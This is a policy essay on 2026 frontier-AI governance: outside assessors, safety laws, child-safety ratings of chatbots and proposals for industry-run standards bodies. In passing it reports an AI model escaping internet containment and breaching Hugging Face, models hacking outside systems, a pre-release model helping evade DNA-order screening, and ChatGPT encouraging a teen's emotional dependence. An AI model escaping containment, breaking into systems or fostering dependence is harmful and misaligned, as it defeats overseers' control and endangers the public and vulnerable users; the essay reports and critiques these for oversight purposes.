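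### Outside assessors

Developers can reply that they publish far more than the law required a few years ago, and that outsiders check their work. The system cards do contain many unfavorable findings. OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's. Six days after release, it added a warning that the absence of observed failures did not prove the model reliable in other settings.

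Outside testers have also found problems before release. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, received early access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and had less than three weeks for its work. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version with one layer of protection, the system-level classifiers, turned off. This version rarely refused requests for help in evading the screening meant to catch orders for dangerous genetic material. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied a new version that refused every such request. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the public was probably not in danger, but the fix added a second layer of protection.

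The value of an outside assessment depends on the terms of access. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5.2 without payment and thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research. METR wrote the first draft of its summary, Anthropic could then review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. To its credit, METR disclosed this arrangement, but readers cannot tell what was in the first draft. The observations dated from 23 September and came out with the model on 9 November.

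Anthropic has since offered METR better terms. In October 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had received access similar to an employee's, and compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes its findings independently. OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask assessors to delay publication.

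These arrangements are a big improvement on a company checking itself. An assessor working in the developer's offices can notice things that are not in any system card, and a company that censored a report too heavily would risk a public dispute. But bank examiners work for the government, and a bank cannot refuse to be examined, whereas METR and the other assessors are there because the developers invited them. They also only assess and report, while the developer still assigns the risk level and decides whether to release the model.

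*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside critique of Google's framework, finds the same weakness. It approves of the new thresholds and a stricter security standard, but says the governance section is thin and the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

### What the law requires

Safety frameworks began as voluntary policies, but some governments now require them. GovAI notes that the companies' frameworks were a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

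California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must publish any material change to the framework, with their reasons, within 30 days. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risk and explains how far outside evaluators were involved. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a materially misleading statement about whether a company is following its framework.

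SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law defines these incidents narrowly, mainly as deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm and models that deceive their own developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk. Developers would probably not have to report a breach like the one in Australia, which had minor direct effects.

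New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. It will similarly require developers to publish and follow a framework, and will give them 72 hours to report a safety incident. The maximum penalty will be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The European Union's AI Act imposes the broadest duties. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed its safety chapter, which requires signatories to write a framework with defined risk tiers and send the Commission's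 AI Office a report on each model.

California's law lets developers choose how dangerous a model must be to reach each risk level, then holds them to what they wrote. This makes breaking a promise riskier, but it also gives a cautious lawyer a reason to advise against making strict ones. Anthropic now maintains a Frontier Compliance Framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so a reader has to check which of the two contains a promise to know whether a court could enforce it.

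## Ratings of AI chatbots for children and families

Few parents will read a system card, but many would like to know whether a chatbot is suitable for their 13-year-old. A label like the ESRB's for games would give them that information. According to a 2026 survey by Common Sense Media's testing arm, two-thirds of 9- to 17-year-olds have used AI chatbots, and they mention ChatGPT far more than any other.

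### Frazier's voluntary rating

In a ProMarket article, legal scholar Kevin Frazier proposed a rating system for AI modeled on Hollywood's film ratings. He wrote it in late 2025, judging by its mention of a bill on AI companions for children that California's legislature had passed "earlier this year" and Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed.

Frazier would classify products by intended use as well as by risk. Besides "child-safe", his suggested categories include "mental-health appropriate", "financial-advisory" and "expert-verified for legal or medical contexts". Developers could voluntarily submit their models to a third party for testing against published criteria. He leaves open whether the third party should be an independent body of experts or an industry coalition, which would resemble the ESRB and the council that sets security standards for payment cards.

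In return, a developer would get a certification to show its customers. Frazier expects this to increase sales to parents and reduce the developer's liability risk, though he doesn't explain why a court would be more lenient with a certified product. The reward also looks weaker than the console licence, because Frazier's plan wouldn't require anyone to refuse an unrated chatbot.

State attorneys general would enforce the ratings. They can already pursue companies for deceptive claims, and Frazier cites Texas's settlement with Pieces Technology, a Dallas company, after the state investigated whether its AI tool was as accurate as the company said. They would take action against developers that falsified a rating, much as the FTC did over San Andreas, and could also monitor the rating body. Frazier wants the state and federal governments to fund the engineers and auditors the attorneys general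 would need.

He anticipates the objection that the system would become "self-serving certification theater" and responds mostly with governance measures. Outsiders would review the methods and results, and members of the governing council would serve staggered terms. He points to the Forest Stewardship Council, a certification body that divides votes equally among industry, environmental and community groups and requires all three to agree.

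This is a good answer to the worry that developers would control the rating body, and a stronger one than the ESRB could have given in 1994. But it doesn't address developers that choose not to submit their chatbots. The maker of a recklessly designed companion chatbot has the most reason not to submit it, and the missing label would not help parents distinguish it from carefully designed products by small companies that had not applied.

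### Ratings without the maker's consent

An outside rater can avoid this problem by testing products whether or not their makers agree. Common Sense Media (2026) launched its Youth AI Safety Institute in May to do such testing, modeled on independent car crash tests. The institute asks a company for information before testing and shows it the findings before publication, but the company cannot approve or edit them. Torney (2025), who leads the assessments, told senators in writing that companies often provided no additional information.

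The Youth AI Safety Institute rates products on five levels of risk, from Minimal to Unacceptable. *How we conduct AI risk assessments* explains that the level depends on a harm's severity and likelihood. A severe harm makes the risk unacceptable even if it is infrequent, while a harm with limited consequences is a moderate risk at most. The overall rating is not an average, so a chatbot's skill at algebra does not offset its mishandling of suicidal teenagers. Like the ESRB, the institute relies on its raters' judgement rather than a formula.

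It holds products to a stricter standard on five "Red Lines": suicide and self-harm, sexual exploitation, dangerous substances, disordered eating, and reinforcing beliefs detached from reality. For example, a product must detect at least 95 percent of clear statements that a user is in crisis.

In 2026 the Youth AI Safety Institute site listed xAI's chatbot Grok and the AI features in Google Search as unacceptable risks, and Anthropic's Claude as a moderate risk. Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation help fund the institute. This is awkward for an outside rater, although the institute's board of advisers excludes current employees of funders, and OpenAI received a very bad rating in October despite its connection.

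Common Sense Media also lobbies for laws on the products it rates. Pluribus News' *Safety group to legislators* reported that it had recommended that state legislators bar minors from companion chatbots, and in March 2026 it supported new chatbot bills in California. A company with a poor rating can therefore dismiss Common Sense Media as a campaigner, but a game publisher could not easily say the same of the ESRB.

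### Testing ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. It is a set of restrictions and features that OpenAI applies to ChatGPT accounts it knows or suspects belong to 13- to 17-year-olds, not a separate app. The institute had already tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts in July and early August, so it repeated the prompts after the launch to see what had changed. It used more than 4,000 prompts in all.

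*Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports that some of ChatGPT's protections worked. The chatbot refused explicit sexual role-play and generally did not give instructions for suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. The institute's director, Tom Siegel, told NPR that ChatGPT's answers in a crisis had become shorter and better.

ChatGPT was much less reliable at getting help for a teenager. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) found that after the launch, ChatGPT failed to refer the user to a crisis service in more than one in four cases where it should have. It fell below the 95 percent threshold on three of the five Red Lines. No parent received an alert when testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account. Alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of conversations on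 sensitive topics.

OpenAI had promised that ChatGPT would not encourage emotional dependence. But when a tester said their friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me." Students could skip the tutoring in Study mode by choosing "Show me the answer", and could get out of the study hours their parents had set by deleting a short prefix. When testers registered as adults and then told ChatGPT they were 13, it acknowledged their age but never switched them to the teen version.

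The institute rated ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18 and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off it. Common Sense Media had earlier rated ChatGPT-5 "high risk", which is one level less severe. The institute was especially worried that parents would trust safeguards that often failed. In *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, Torney told Dupré (2026) that parents would expect a chatbot that warned them of trouble and didn't act like a friend or simply do the homework.

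### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI rejected the findings on alerts. Linking a parent's account to a teenager's takes several hours, and the company said that most of the testing may have ended before the controls were active, in a statement quoted in ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). Siegel replied in NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) that several accounts had been linked for longer and still produced no alerts.

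Only older accounts produced alerts, so the institute concluded that alerts depend on an account's history. OpenAI's objection is serious, because older accounts would also have had time to finish linking. Siegel's reply is good evidence that slow linking was not the whole problem, but "several" accounts is a small sample for judging how often the alerts fail.

OpenAI also said that its age prediction can take up to two weeks and that users get some extra protection in the meantime. The institute tested this over "many days", which may not have been long enough. OpenAI said that, after consulting teenagers and education experts, it deliberately let students leave study hours. This is a fair design choice, but a parent who sets study hours probably expects them to be harder to leave.

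OpenAI's weakest answer was on crisis referrals. The company said its own data showed that ChatGPT was displaying hotline information to under-18s more often, but that could be true while ChatGPT still missed a quarter of the cases that needed it. These failures alone would justify the worst rating under the institute's method.

The rating alone is not enough for a parent to decide what to do, because the institute rates each product by itself. Some teenagers who lose access to ChatGPT will stop using chatbots, but others will move to one with fewer protections.

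### The same chatbot in the app stores

Parents who look up ChatGPT in an app store get a much more reassuring answer.

| Rater | Grade | Evidence | What the grade measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's App Store | 13+ | OpenAI's answers to Apple's questions | Type and frequency of sensitive content |
| Google Play | Teen | OpenAI's answers to IARC's questionnaire | Maturity of the content |
| Youth AI Safety Institute | Unacceptable risk for under-18s | The institute's own tests | Likelihood and severity of harm |

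App store ratings are based on questionnaires that developers fill out about their own apps, and they mainly measure content. Google warns that its ratings do not show whether an app is designed for a particular age, which many parents probably do not realize. Apple's *Age Ratings* allows a 13+ app to contain infrequent sexual content or realistic violence, and 9to5Mac reported that Apple tells developers to include their chatbots' output when rating their apps. But a chatbot can harm a teenager in crisis without producing any violence, sex or swearing.

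Apple's rating also depends on safeguards that the institute disputes. According to the App Store listing for *ChatGPT* from before the teen version launched, some content may deserve a higher rating, but the developer manages access to it through means including age assurance and parental controls. If those safeguards fail, the 13+ rating is too low.

### A nutrition label for models

ImpactBench, which the MIT Media Lab and partners at two California universities launched in October 2026, grades AI models but does not give them age ratings. It summarises each model's results in an "AI Nutrition Label" covering psychological, physical and social effects. *Reading the Label on AI* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) reports that the researchers tested ten models in 48,540 conversations, with another AI playing the user. They scored the models on 809 measures, with an average of six conversations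 per measure for each model. Readers can open the transcript of every conversation behind a grade.

The label covers benefits as well as harms. Models showed the desired behaviour in 69 percent of the tests for it, but avoided harmful behaviour in only 53 percent of the tests for harm. The researchers ran every scenario once with a simulated adult and once with a simulated teenager. Models were slightly more careful with teenagers overall, but scored 20 percentage points worse with them on one measure of emotional dependence.

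ImpactBench makes models easy to compare, and anyone can check its evidence. It is less useful for judging a product like ChatGPT for Teens, because parental alerts and age checks are part of the product, not the model. In *Making AI safety evaluations smarter*, Torney argues that tests that omit such features can score "a version of the product no teen has ever used". The institute's method comes closer to real use, though he admits that a researcher with a test account is not a teenager.

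### Content that nobody has seen before

The ESRB's raters can watch a game's most extreme scenes because its developer has already made them, but a chatbot writes its answers during the conversation. A Senate bill, the *SAFE KIDS ACT* (2026), defines a chatbot partly as a system whose responses its provider has not fully determined in advance. Even if OpenAI were completely honest, it therefore could not send a rater a video of everything ChatGPT might tell a child.

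Testers have to estimate how often a chatbot fails. If it gives a dangerous answer with probability f, the chance that n independent tests will find at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in one of every 1,000 conversations about self-harm, testers who run 100 such conversations have only about a 10 percent chance of seeing the problem. They would need about 3,000 to raise that chance to 95 percent. If a million teenagers each had one such conversation, about a thousand would get a dangerous answer. Testers need far fewer conversations to detect the problem in a chatbot that misses one crisis in four. Rating will become harder as chatbots improve, because the remaining failures will be rare but may still affect many children.

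A rating can also go out of date quickly. Torney says a full assessment can take weeks, by which time the product may have changed. Games change after release too, but anyone can still check a disputed scene on a disc. The argument over ChatGPT's alerts was harder to settle because the result may have depended on an account's age and history.

Meta tried to use a familiar label for this kind of product when it announced in October 2025 that PG-13 film ratings would guide what teenagers saw on Instagram. The Motion Picture Association demanded that Meta stop linking its teen accounts and AI tools to film ratings (Ortutay, 2025, *Meta hit with cease-and-desist letter over use of ‘PG-13 ratings’*). The association argued that AI could not replicate its human raters, according to TheWrap's *MPA Sends Meta Cease-and-Desist Letter Over Using ‘PG-13’*. In March 2026 Meta agreed to limit its use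 of the term. The association was protecting its trademark, but it was also right that its ratings differed from Meta's. A parent who sees PG-13 on a film knows that people have watched it, whereas on Instagram the label described the standard Meta's filters were meant to meet.

Several features of game ratings would still work well for chatbots. Parents could use an age category, with descriptors for risks such as emotional dependence or unreliable crisis support. Apple and Google could require an outside test before listing a chatbot as suitable for children, although teenagers could still reach ChatGPT through its website. The label would need to include a date and the settings the raters tested, and it should grade how reliably the safeguards work as well as what content a child might see.

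### A duty of care or a label

A company can label a dangerous product and still sell it. *It's Time for Accountability*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation on 30 November 2026, therefore calls for a federal duty of care. Chatbot companies would have to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harms to minors, test for those harms and publish the results. Families could sue companies that failed to do so.

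The group argues that companies can quietly abandon voluntary commitments that hinder growth, and that they have a strong incentive to keep users talking. Meta, for example, was training chatbots to message users first. Even if the big companies keep their promises, teenagers may prefer chatbots with weaker safeguards. The greatest advantage of a duty of care over a voluntary rating is that it would cover those chatbots too. *Child Safety Through Parental Authority*, from the conservative America First Policy Institute, also concludes that the voluntary approach has failed.

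Americans for Responsible Innovation is too optimistic in thinking that such a law would probably have made OpenAI find and fix the problems in ChatGPT for Teens before launch. OpenAI disputes that its safeguards failed in the way the institute described, so it might have tested them itself and judged them adequate. A duty of care that relies on the company's own tests would still be self-rating until a case came to court. Lawsuits also come after the harm, and the defendant may be unable to pay. Character.AI, a companion chatbot company sued several times over teenagers' suicides, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026.

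Frazier objects to legislation mainly because states could impose different requirements. He imagines two states that both require AI companions for children to be "factually accurate" but disagree about the right answer to a question on faith or sexual identity. A large company could afford to run two versions, but he puts the average startup's operating budget at $55,000 a month. The cost of following many laws is a problem for small firms, though his example of a direct conflict is hypothetical. The state laws listed in Privacy Security Academy's *AI Chatbots and the Future of Online Safety* (2025) mostly dealt with different matters, so a company could obey all of them at once. California's covered companion chatbots, Maine's covered disclosure in commerce, and those in Illinois, Nevada and Utah covered AI in mental health care.

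Some opponents of strict rules also object to relying on labels. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, ITIF, a technology policy think tank, supports industry best practices but advises against relying on warning labels or banning chatbots for all minors. It wants Congress to require a setting on phones and computers that lets parents mark an account as a child's. If a parent had turned it on, this setting would fix one of the failures in the institute's tests, because ChatGPT would no longer have to guess the age of a 13-year-old who had registered as an adult.

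## The 2026 proposals for an industry-run AI standards or ratings body

Chatbot labels would mainly serve parents. The 2026 debate in Washington over frontier models was about who should check that a new model is safe to release. By September, the White House was choosing between two kinds of industry-run body.

### From export controls to two options

After Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls, which restrict the supply of technology to foreigners, and forced the company to disable the model. The White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Both restrictions ended through informal negotiations before the end of July, according to Thomas (2026) in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*. He adds that neither the developers nor, it seemed, the government thought this improvised approach was working.

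In June, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google set out how they thought Washington should govern frontier AI. Google modelled its plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American securities brokers under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Mark Thomas, then a student at Harvard Law School, had suggested the same model in April. *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) gives his reasons.

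Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind followed in July with a personal essay calling for a standards body of this kind, paid for by the industry and supervised by the federal government. He told Axios that he wanted it working before the end of the year. Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an independent regulator that would be modelled on FINRA and report to the SEC. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the proposal.

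Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called President Trump in the week of 17 August and raised concerns about a national AI regulator, according to a Politico report relayed in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026). By early September, the two remaining options were a body like FINRA, funded by the companies it would oversee, and a voluntary ratings scheme like the film industry's.

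Constantin sees the call as part of a pattern in which binding reviews become voluntary after companies contact the White House. The timing is consistent with this, but it does not prove that Zuckerberg changed anyone's mind. Trump opposes federal AI legislation anyway, and a full copy of FINRA would require such legislation.

### How FINRA works

FINRA is a supervised self-regulatory organisation, a private industry body that answers to a government agency and whose rules legally bind its members. The SEC has governed financial markets through such bodies since 1934. A company that wants to sell shares can choose between stock exchanges with different rules, but a brokerage firm must belong to FINRA to trade securities.

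FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms. Industry fees fund its $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as the SEC's. Its rules cover ethical conduct, customer protection, record-keeping and fraud, among other things.

FINRA's fast rulemaking is a large part of its appeal as a model for AI. A minor rule change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it. A major revision must first go through public comment and SEC approval, which often takes a few months, but Congress rarely acts that fast.

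FINRA also examines its members and investigates suspected violations. It can fine a broker, order it to repay customers, suspend it or bar it from the business permanently. The broker can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

Self-regulation in the securities industry has had scandals. In 1994, researchers noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq market avoided quoting prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept their profit margins wide. The SEC responded by requiring more diverse boards, with seats for the public. FINRA's board now has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. FINRA also set up a whistleblower office after Bernie Madoff's fraud. Critics still say that it is not transparent enough and that it has a conflict of interest because it spends the fines it collects.

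Industry funds both FINRA and the ESRB, but a game company can leave the ESRB's system by selling its games on Steam, while a broker that leaves FINRA has to stop trading.

### A supervised body for frontier AI

Thomas has a detailed plan for adapting this approach. Any developer with a model trained using at least 10²⁶ floating point operations (basic arithmetic steps) would have to join. Only a handful of models on the market had reached that threshold by July. Because the threshold measures the computing used to train a model rather than what the model can do, he wants a capability test to replace it eventually. The supervising agency would decide when to switch, because existing members would be tempted to draw the line to their own advantage.

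He changed the board's structure between April and July. Every member firm had a seat in the first version, but in the second the firms elect a smaller group of industry governors, which makes it harder for one company to pass rules that suit only itself. Independent governors outnumber the industry governors by two or three, and a new independent governor needs the votes of a majority of each group. All governors serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board can remove them.

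That last rule is a response to *Trump v. Slaughter*, a Supreme Court case about the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. Thomas writes that the president can now dismiss them at will, so any supervising agency will follow the party in power. He therefore relies on the private board, not the agency, for independence from politics. This is a serious argument for a private body, though the game industry did not need it in 1994. But the agency he proposes would approve the budget, veto board candidates and edit the rules, so a determined president could still interfere.

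The technical staff would write the criteria, and the board would approve them. The agency could ask for a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and write its own if the response was inadequate. Thomas thinks that without this pressure the body would write one set of rules to satisfy the law and then stop. Lieberman's threat, which produced the ESRB, faded after 1994. Thomas's design would in effect make such a threat permanent, since the threat would return whenever a new risk appeared.

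Every rule would also need the agency's approval, because American constitutional law does not let a private body make binding rules on its own. The judge who rejected Minnesota's law on game sales had objected that the ESRB had no duty to answer to the public. Letting companies appeal the body's decisions to an agency and then to a court would address much of that objection.

Thomas gives the example of a rule for models that score above a set threshold on a test of biological risk. The developer would have to submit the results of further specified tests before release and, if they were bad, add safeguards or hold the model back. If the company released the model anyway, the body could suspend it and impose fines, and the agency could sue if the body failed to act.

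In the July version, the body's own staff would also test and audit models, from the selection of training data to monitoring after release. Models that a company uses only internally would have to pass too. Developers, who now define the risk levels used to grade their own models, would no longer write the grading scale.

Thomas argues that competitors who run a body together would still have reason to punish each other, because each rule burdens some developers more than others and so some firm will always gain from enforcing it against a rival. This is plausible for rules that affect companies unevenly, but less convincing for a rule that all of them dislike, such as a long testing period before release. The agency's power to enforce rules directly would matter more in that case.

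The small membership might also make the body hesitate to use its strongest penalty. He expects perhaps a dozen members, which makes them easy to watch but gives each great influence. FINRA can bar a small broker and hardly anyone else notices, but if an AI body suspended the main model of OpenAI or Google, millions of customers would lose a tool they used every day.

### Paying for it, and reaching foreign models

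Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year. At that rate, 200 engineers would cost $200 million, less than a sixth of FINRA's budget. Government salary rules make it very hard for an agency to pay that much, which is one of his main reasons for preferring a private body.

In April he wanted the developers to pay fees. By July he was proposing to charge the companies that sell computing power instead, which would pass the charge on to their customers, so that no single developer could use its contribution as leverage. The law would set a minimum and maximum charge as a share of spending on computing.

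Each developer would also appoint safety officers, who might need a licence from the body to sign off on a model's tests. The officers would form a cross-company committee with direct access to the board. An officer who refused to approve a model would have a professional licence to protect and colleagues at other companies to support the decision. This is one of the better ideas in the design because the people most likely to notice a problem at a company usually work there.

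Foreign developers would have to follow the rules without a vote or a seat on the board. Thomas thinks Congress would never let a Chinese firm vote on American rules or test the hacking abilities of an American model. American cloud companies could offer a foreign model only if the body had certified it.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to control because their developers may have no reason to cooperate. He would leave them to the agency, which could keep a register of approved models and test them at public expense. A business that used one would have to declare that it had not weakened the model's safeguards. He admits this would not stop a determined individual but expects it to cover most business use.

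The proposals also differ on which agency should supervise the industry body. The Bessent plan reportedly chose the SEC, which knows how to oversee private regulators but cannot judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI and Thomas prefer to build on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing centre in the Commerce Department. In April Thomas had wanted a new agency, but he later thought it could take years to set up.

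Congress would have to pass a law to make membership compulsory and the rules binding. The law would also need an antitrust exemption, like the one in Lieberman's bill, so that rivals could agree on safety rules. Until then, the president could sponsor a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which gives the government special powers over industry. The government could also refuse to buy from developers that ignored the resulting standards.

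### A ratings scheme on the film model

The other option has a much simpler structure. If it followed Hollywood's system closely, the largest developers would form an association, write the criteria and pay for a rating board. Members would have to submit their frontier models, and other developers could choose whether to do so. The board's staff would assign the ratings, so the board would be an industry-run rating body rather than another form of self-rating.

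The association could not stop anyone from releasing a model with a poor rating. Cloud providers, app stores and business customers would decide whether to refuse it, as cinemas decide whom to admit. The government would not assign ratings or punish companies for ignoring them, though the FTC could still act against a developer that lied about a rating.

The biggest advantage of a film-style ratings board is that companies could start it without Congress. It would also give the White House no way to hold back a model whose maker it disliked, which is a reasonable concern after the treatment of Fable 5. But the board could only describe a model and rely on others to act on the description, whereas a body like FINRA could forbid the release.

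In late September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly planning an unsupervised standards body, which would be a third arrangement. It looks like a fallback, since they had originally wanted supervision.

### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

The White House chose neither option. On 29 September 2026, Trump hosted the leaders of the big AI companies and published the one-page Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

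Trump signed it. The other signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which run the two largest cloud services, did not sign.

The companies promised what the document calls "four layers of controls and audits", according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and make sure that models do not break into computer systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again. An independent committee of the board of directors receives the reports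 and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards as models improve. They accepted that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

The published accounts of the text mention no deadlines. Trump called the deal "morally binding", and Duball notes that the White House announced no way of enforcing it. Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with misuse. He did not name the FTC, which is the agency that could treat a broken public promise as deception, as it did with the label on San Andreas.

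The table compares the accord with the two options.

| | Supervised body, in Thomas's design | Ratings scheme on the film model | Joint Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who joins | All frontier developers, by law | Members of an association, others if they wish | Six companies that signed |
| Who writes the criteria | The body's staff and board, with the agency's approval | The association | Each company, with regular joint meetings |
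| Who checks | The body's staff | The association's raters | The company, an outside auditor and a board committee |
| Penalty | Fines, suspension of a model | Refusal by cloud providers, app stores or customers | None announced |
| Role of government | Approves rules, hears appeals, can enforce directly | None in the ratings | Signed the document |

The accord most resembles a promise by each company to have its own safety work audited. It creates no common scale, so nobody could use it to compare two models. An auditor can also confirm that a company's controls work as intended without judging whether the company's goals for them were strict enough.

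*Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the companies had already adopted several of the accord's practices, and that the leading developers already had controls of the kind described in the first layer. Those controls do not always work. In August, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had escaped a system meant to keep it off the internet and then breached Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

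### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump said after the meeting that he was considering a ten-person safety committee and would soon name an "AI czar". Within a week he announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton chaired the SEC in Trump's first term, so he has experience overseeing FINRA. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reported that Vice President JD Vance and Bessent are also members. Bessent had helped develop the plan for a supervised body.

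Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the force will consult AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations. This is a broader group than the seven game companies that met in 1994.

By mid-October the force was at work, with a 120-day deadline that would fall in about February 2027. It told AI companies to report incidents and warned them that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The reporting instruction filled an obvious gap, because under the accord's four layers, bad news goes to a company's board and not to the government. OpenAI had taken about three months to tell Australia about the breach of the country's Medicare portal.

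The developers have made some progress on outside scrutiny. Anthropic's new terms for METR and OpenAI's agreements with outside assessors both fit the third layer of the accord, though the companies may well have planned them without it.

### The case for self-policing

The best argument for leaving safety to developers is that nobody else understands the models well enough. Trump made a version of it to reporters: "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models." Thomas, who wants binding rules, agrees that the models are hard for outsiders to understand. The most important facts about training and testing are company secrets or exist only in employees' heads. AI also changes faster than the law, so rules written for one generation of models need rewriting for the next.

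House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technical progress had "rendered obsolete" the principles in an earlier report by a House task force on AI. A standard that companies revise at regular meetings can at least keep up with that progress.

Companies also have commercial reasons to be careful. Huang said at the White House that "safety is how trust is earned". This applies most to business customers, who can switch suppliers after a security failure. Console makers kept ratings for a similar reason after the threat of legislation had passed.

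David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, welcomed the accord as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, called the framework a positive step in many ways but said other questions about governing frontier AI remained unanswered (*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*).

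Vinh Nguyen, former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that self-regulation can be effective, but that safety, security and public trust also require cooperation with the government and other groups. The ESRB's history supports his view, since its retail enforcement became reliable only after outsiders had tested it and published the results.

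### The case against

On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The report helped critics of self-policing. The accord's second layer depends on an internal team, and the report suggests that executives can disregard such a team's warnings even when they are right.

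The other two layers could help. An outside auditor might have heard the same warnings, and a board committee might have acted on them. But the company chooses the auditor, and the reported terms do not require it to publish the auditor's findings. Directors also have a duty to shareholders, who may lose a lot of money if a release is late.

Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, told NPR that reducing AI's risks required "robust legal liability, regulation and fundamentally changing the race dynamics". Of these, the race matters most, because it may lead companies to break promises they made sincerely. A developer that spends longer on safety releases its model later, loses customers and may lose the investors who pay for the next model. Anthropic gave competition as one reason for dropping its promise to pause. The accord binds all six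 companies to the same general duties, but none can be sure that the others will spend as much on meeting those duties.

A supervised body would reduce this problem by making every developer follow the same rules, which would set a minimum that no competitor could go below. A company could still lose time by doing more than the rules required, so Thomas overstates the benefit when he says that no developer would then face a disadvantage for investing in safety.

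### Liability, insurance and competing bodies

Courts could punish careless developers without any new body. OpenAI already faces a class action over the breach of Hugging Face, and Anthropic warned investors before its share offering that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". An advantage of liability is that officials don't need to know in advance what a safe model looks like, because the company that knows most about the model pays if it is wrong about its safety.

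This works reasonably well for ordinary harms, such as a stolen database, but badly for catastrophes. Thomas argues that a developer will give too little weight to a disaster that would bankrupt it, because it cannot pay more than it is worth. If a company worth $100 billion causes $1 trillion of damage, for example, other people bear nine-tenths of the cost.

Insurance only partly fills the gap. The pool of private nuclear insurers in the United States, which the government has to back, offers policies of $500 million, while a single airliner may carry $750 million to $2 billion of cover. Insurers have recently reduced cyber risks, but mostly by making clients adopt old precautions such as prompt software updates. That experience is of little use for deciding when a frontier model is too dangerous to release.

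The nuclear industry also has a self-regulatory body that no agency supervises, set up after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. It is a more encouraging precedent for the plan by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, but it works alongside a government regulator that closely monitors every plant, and the AI companies would have no such regulator.

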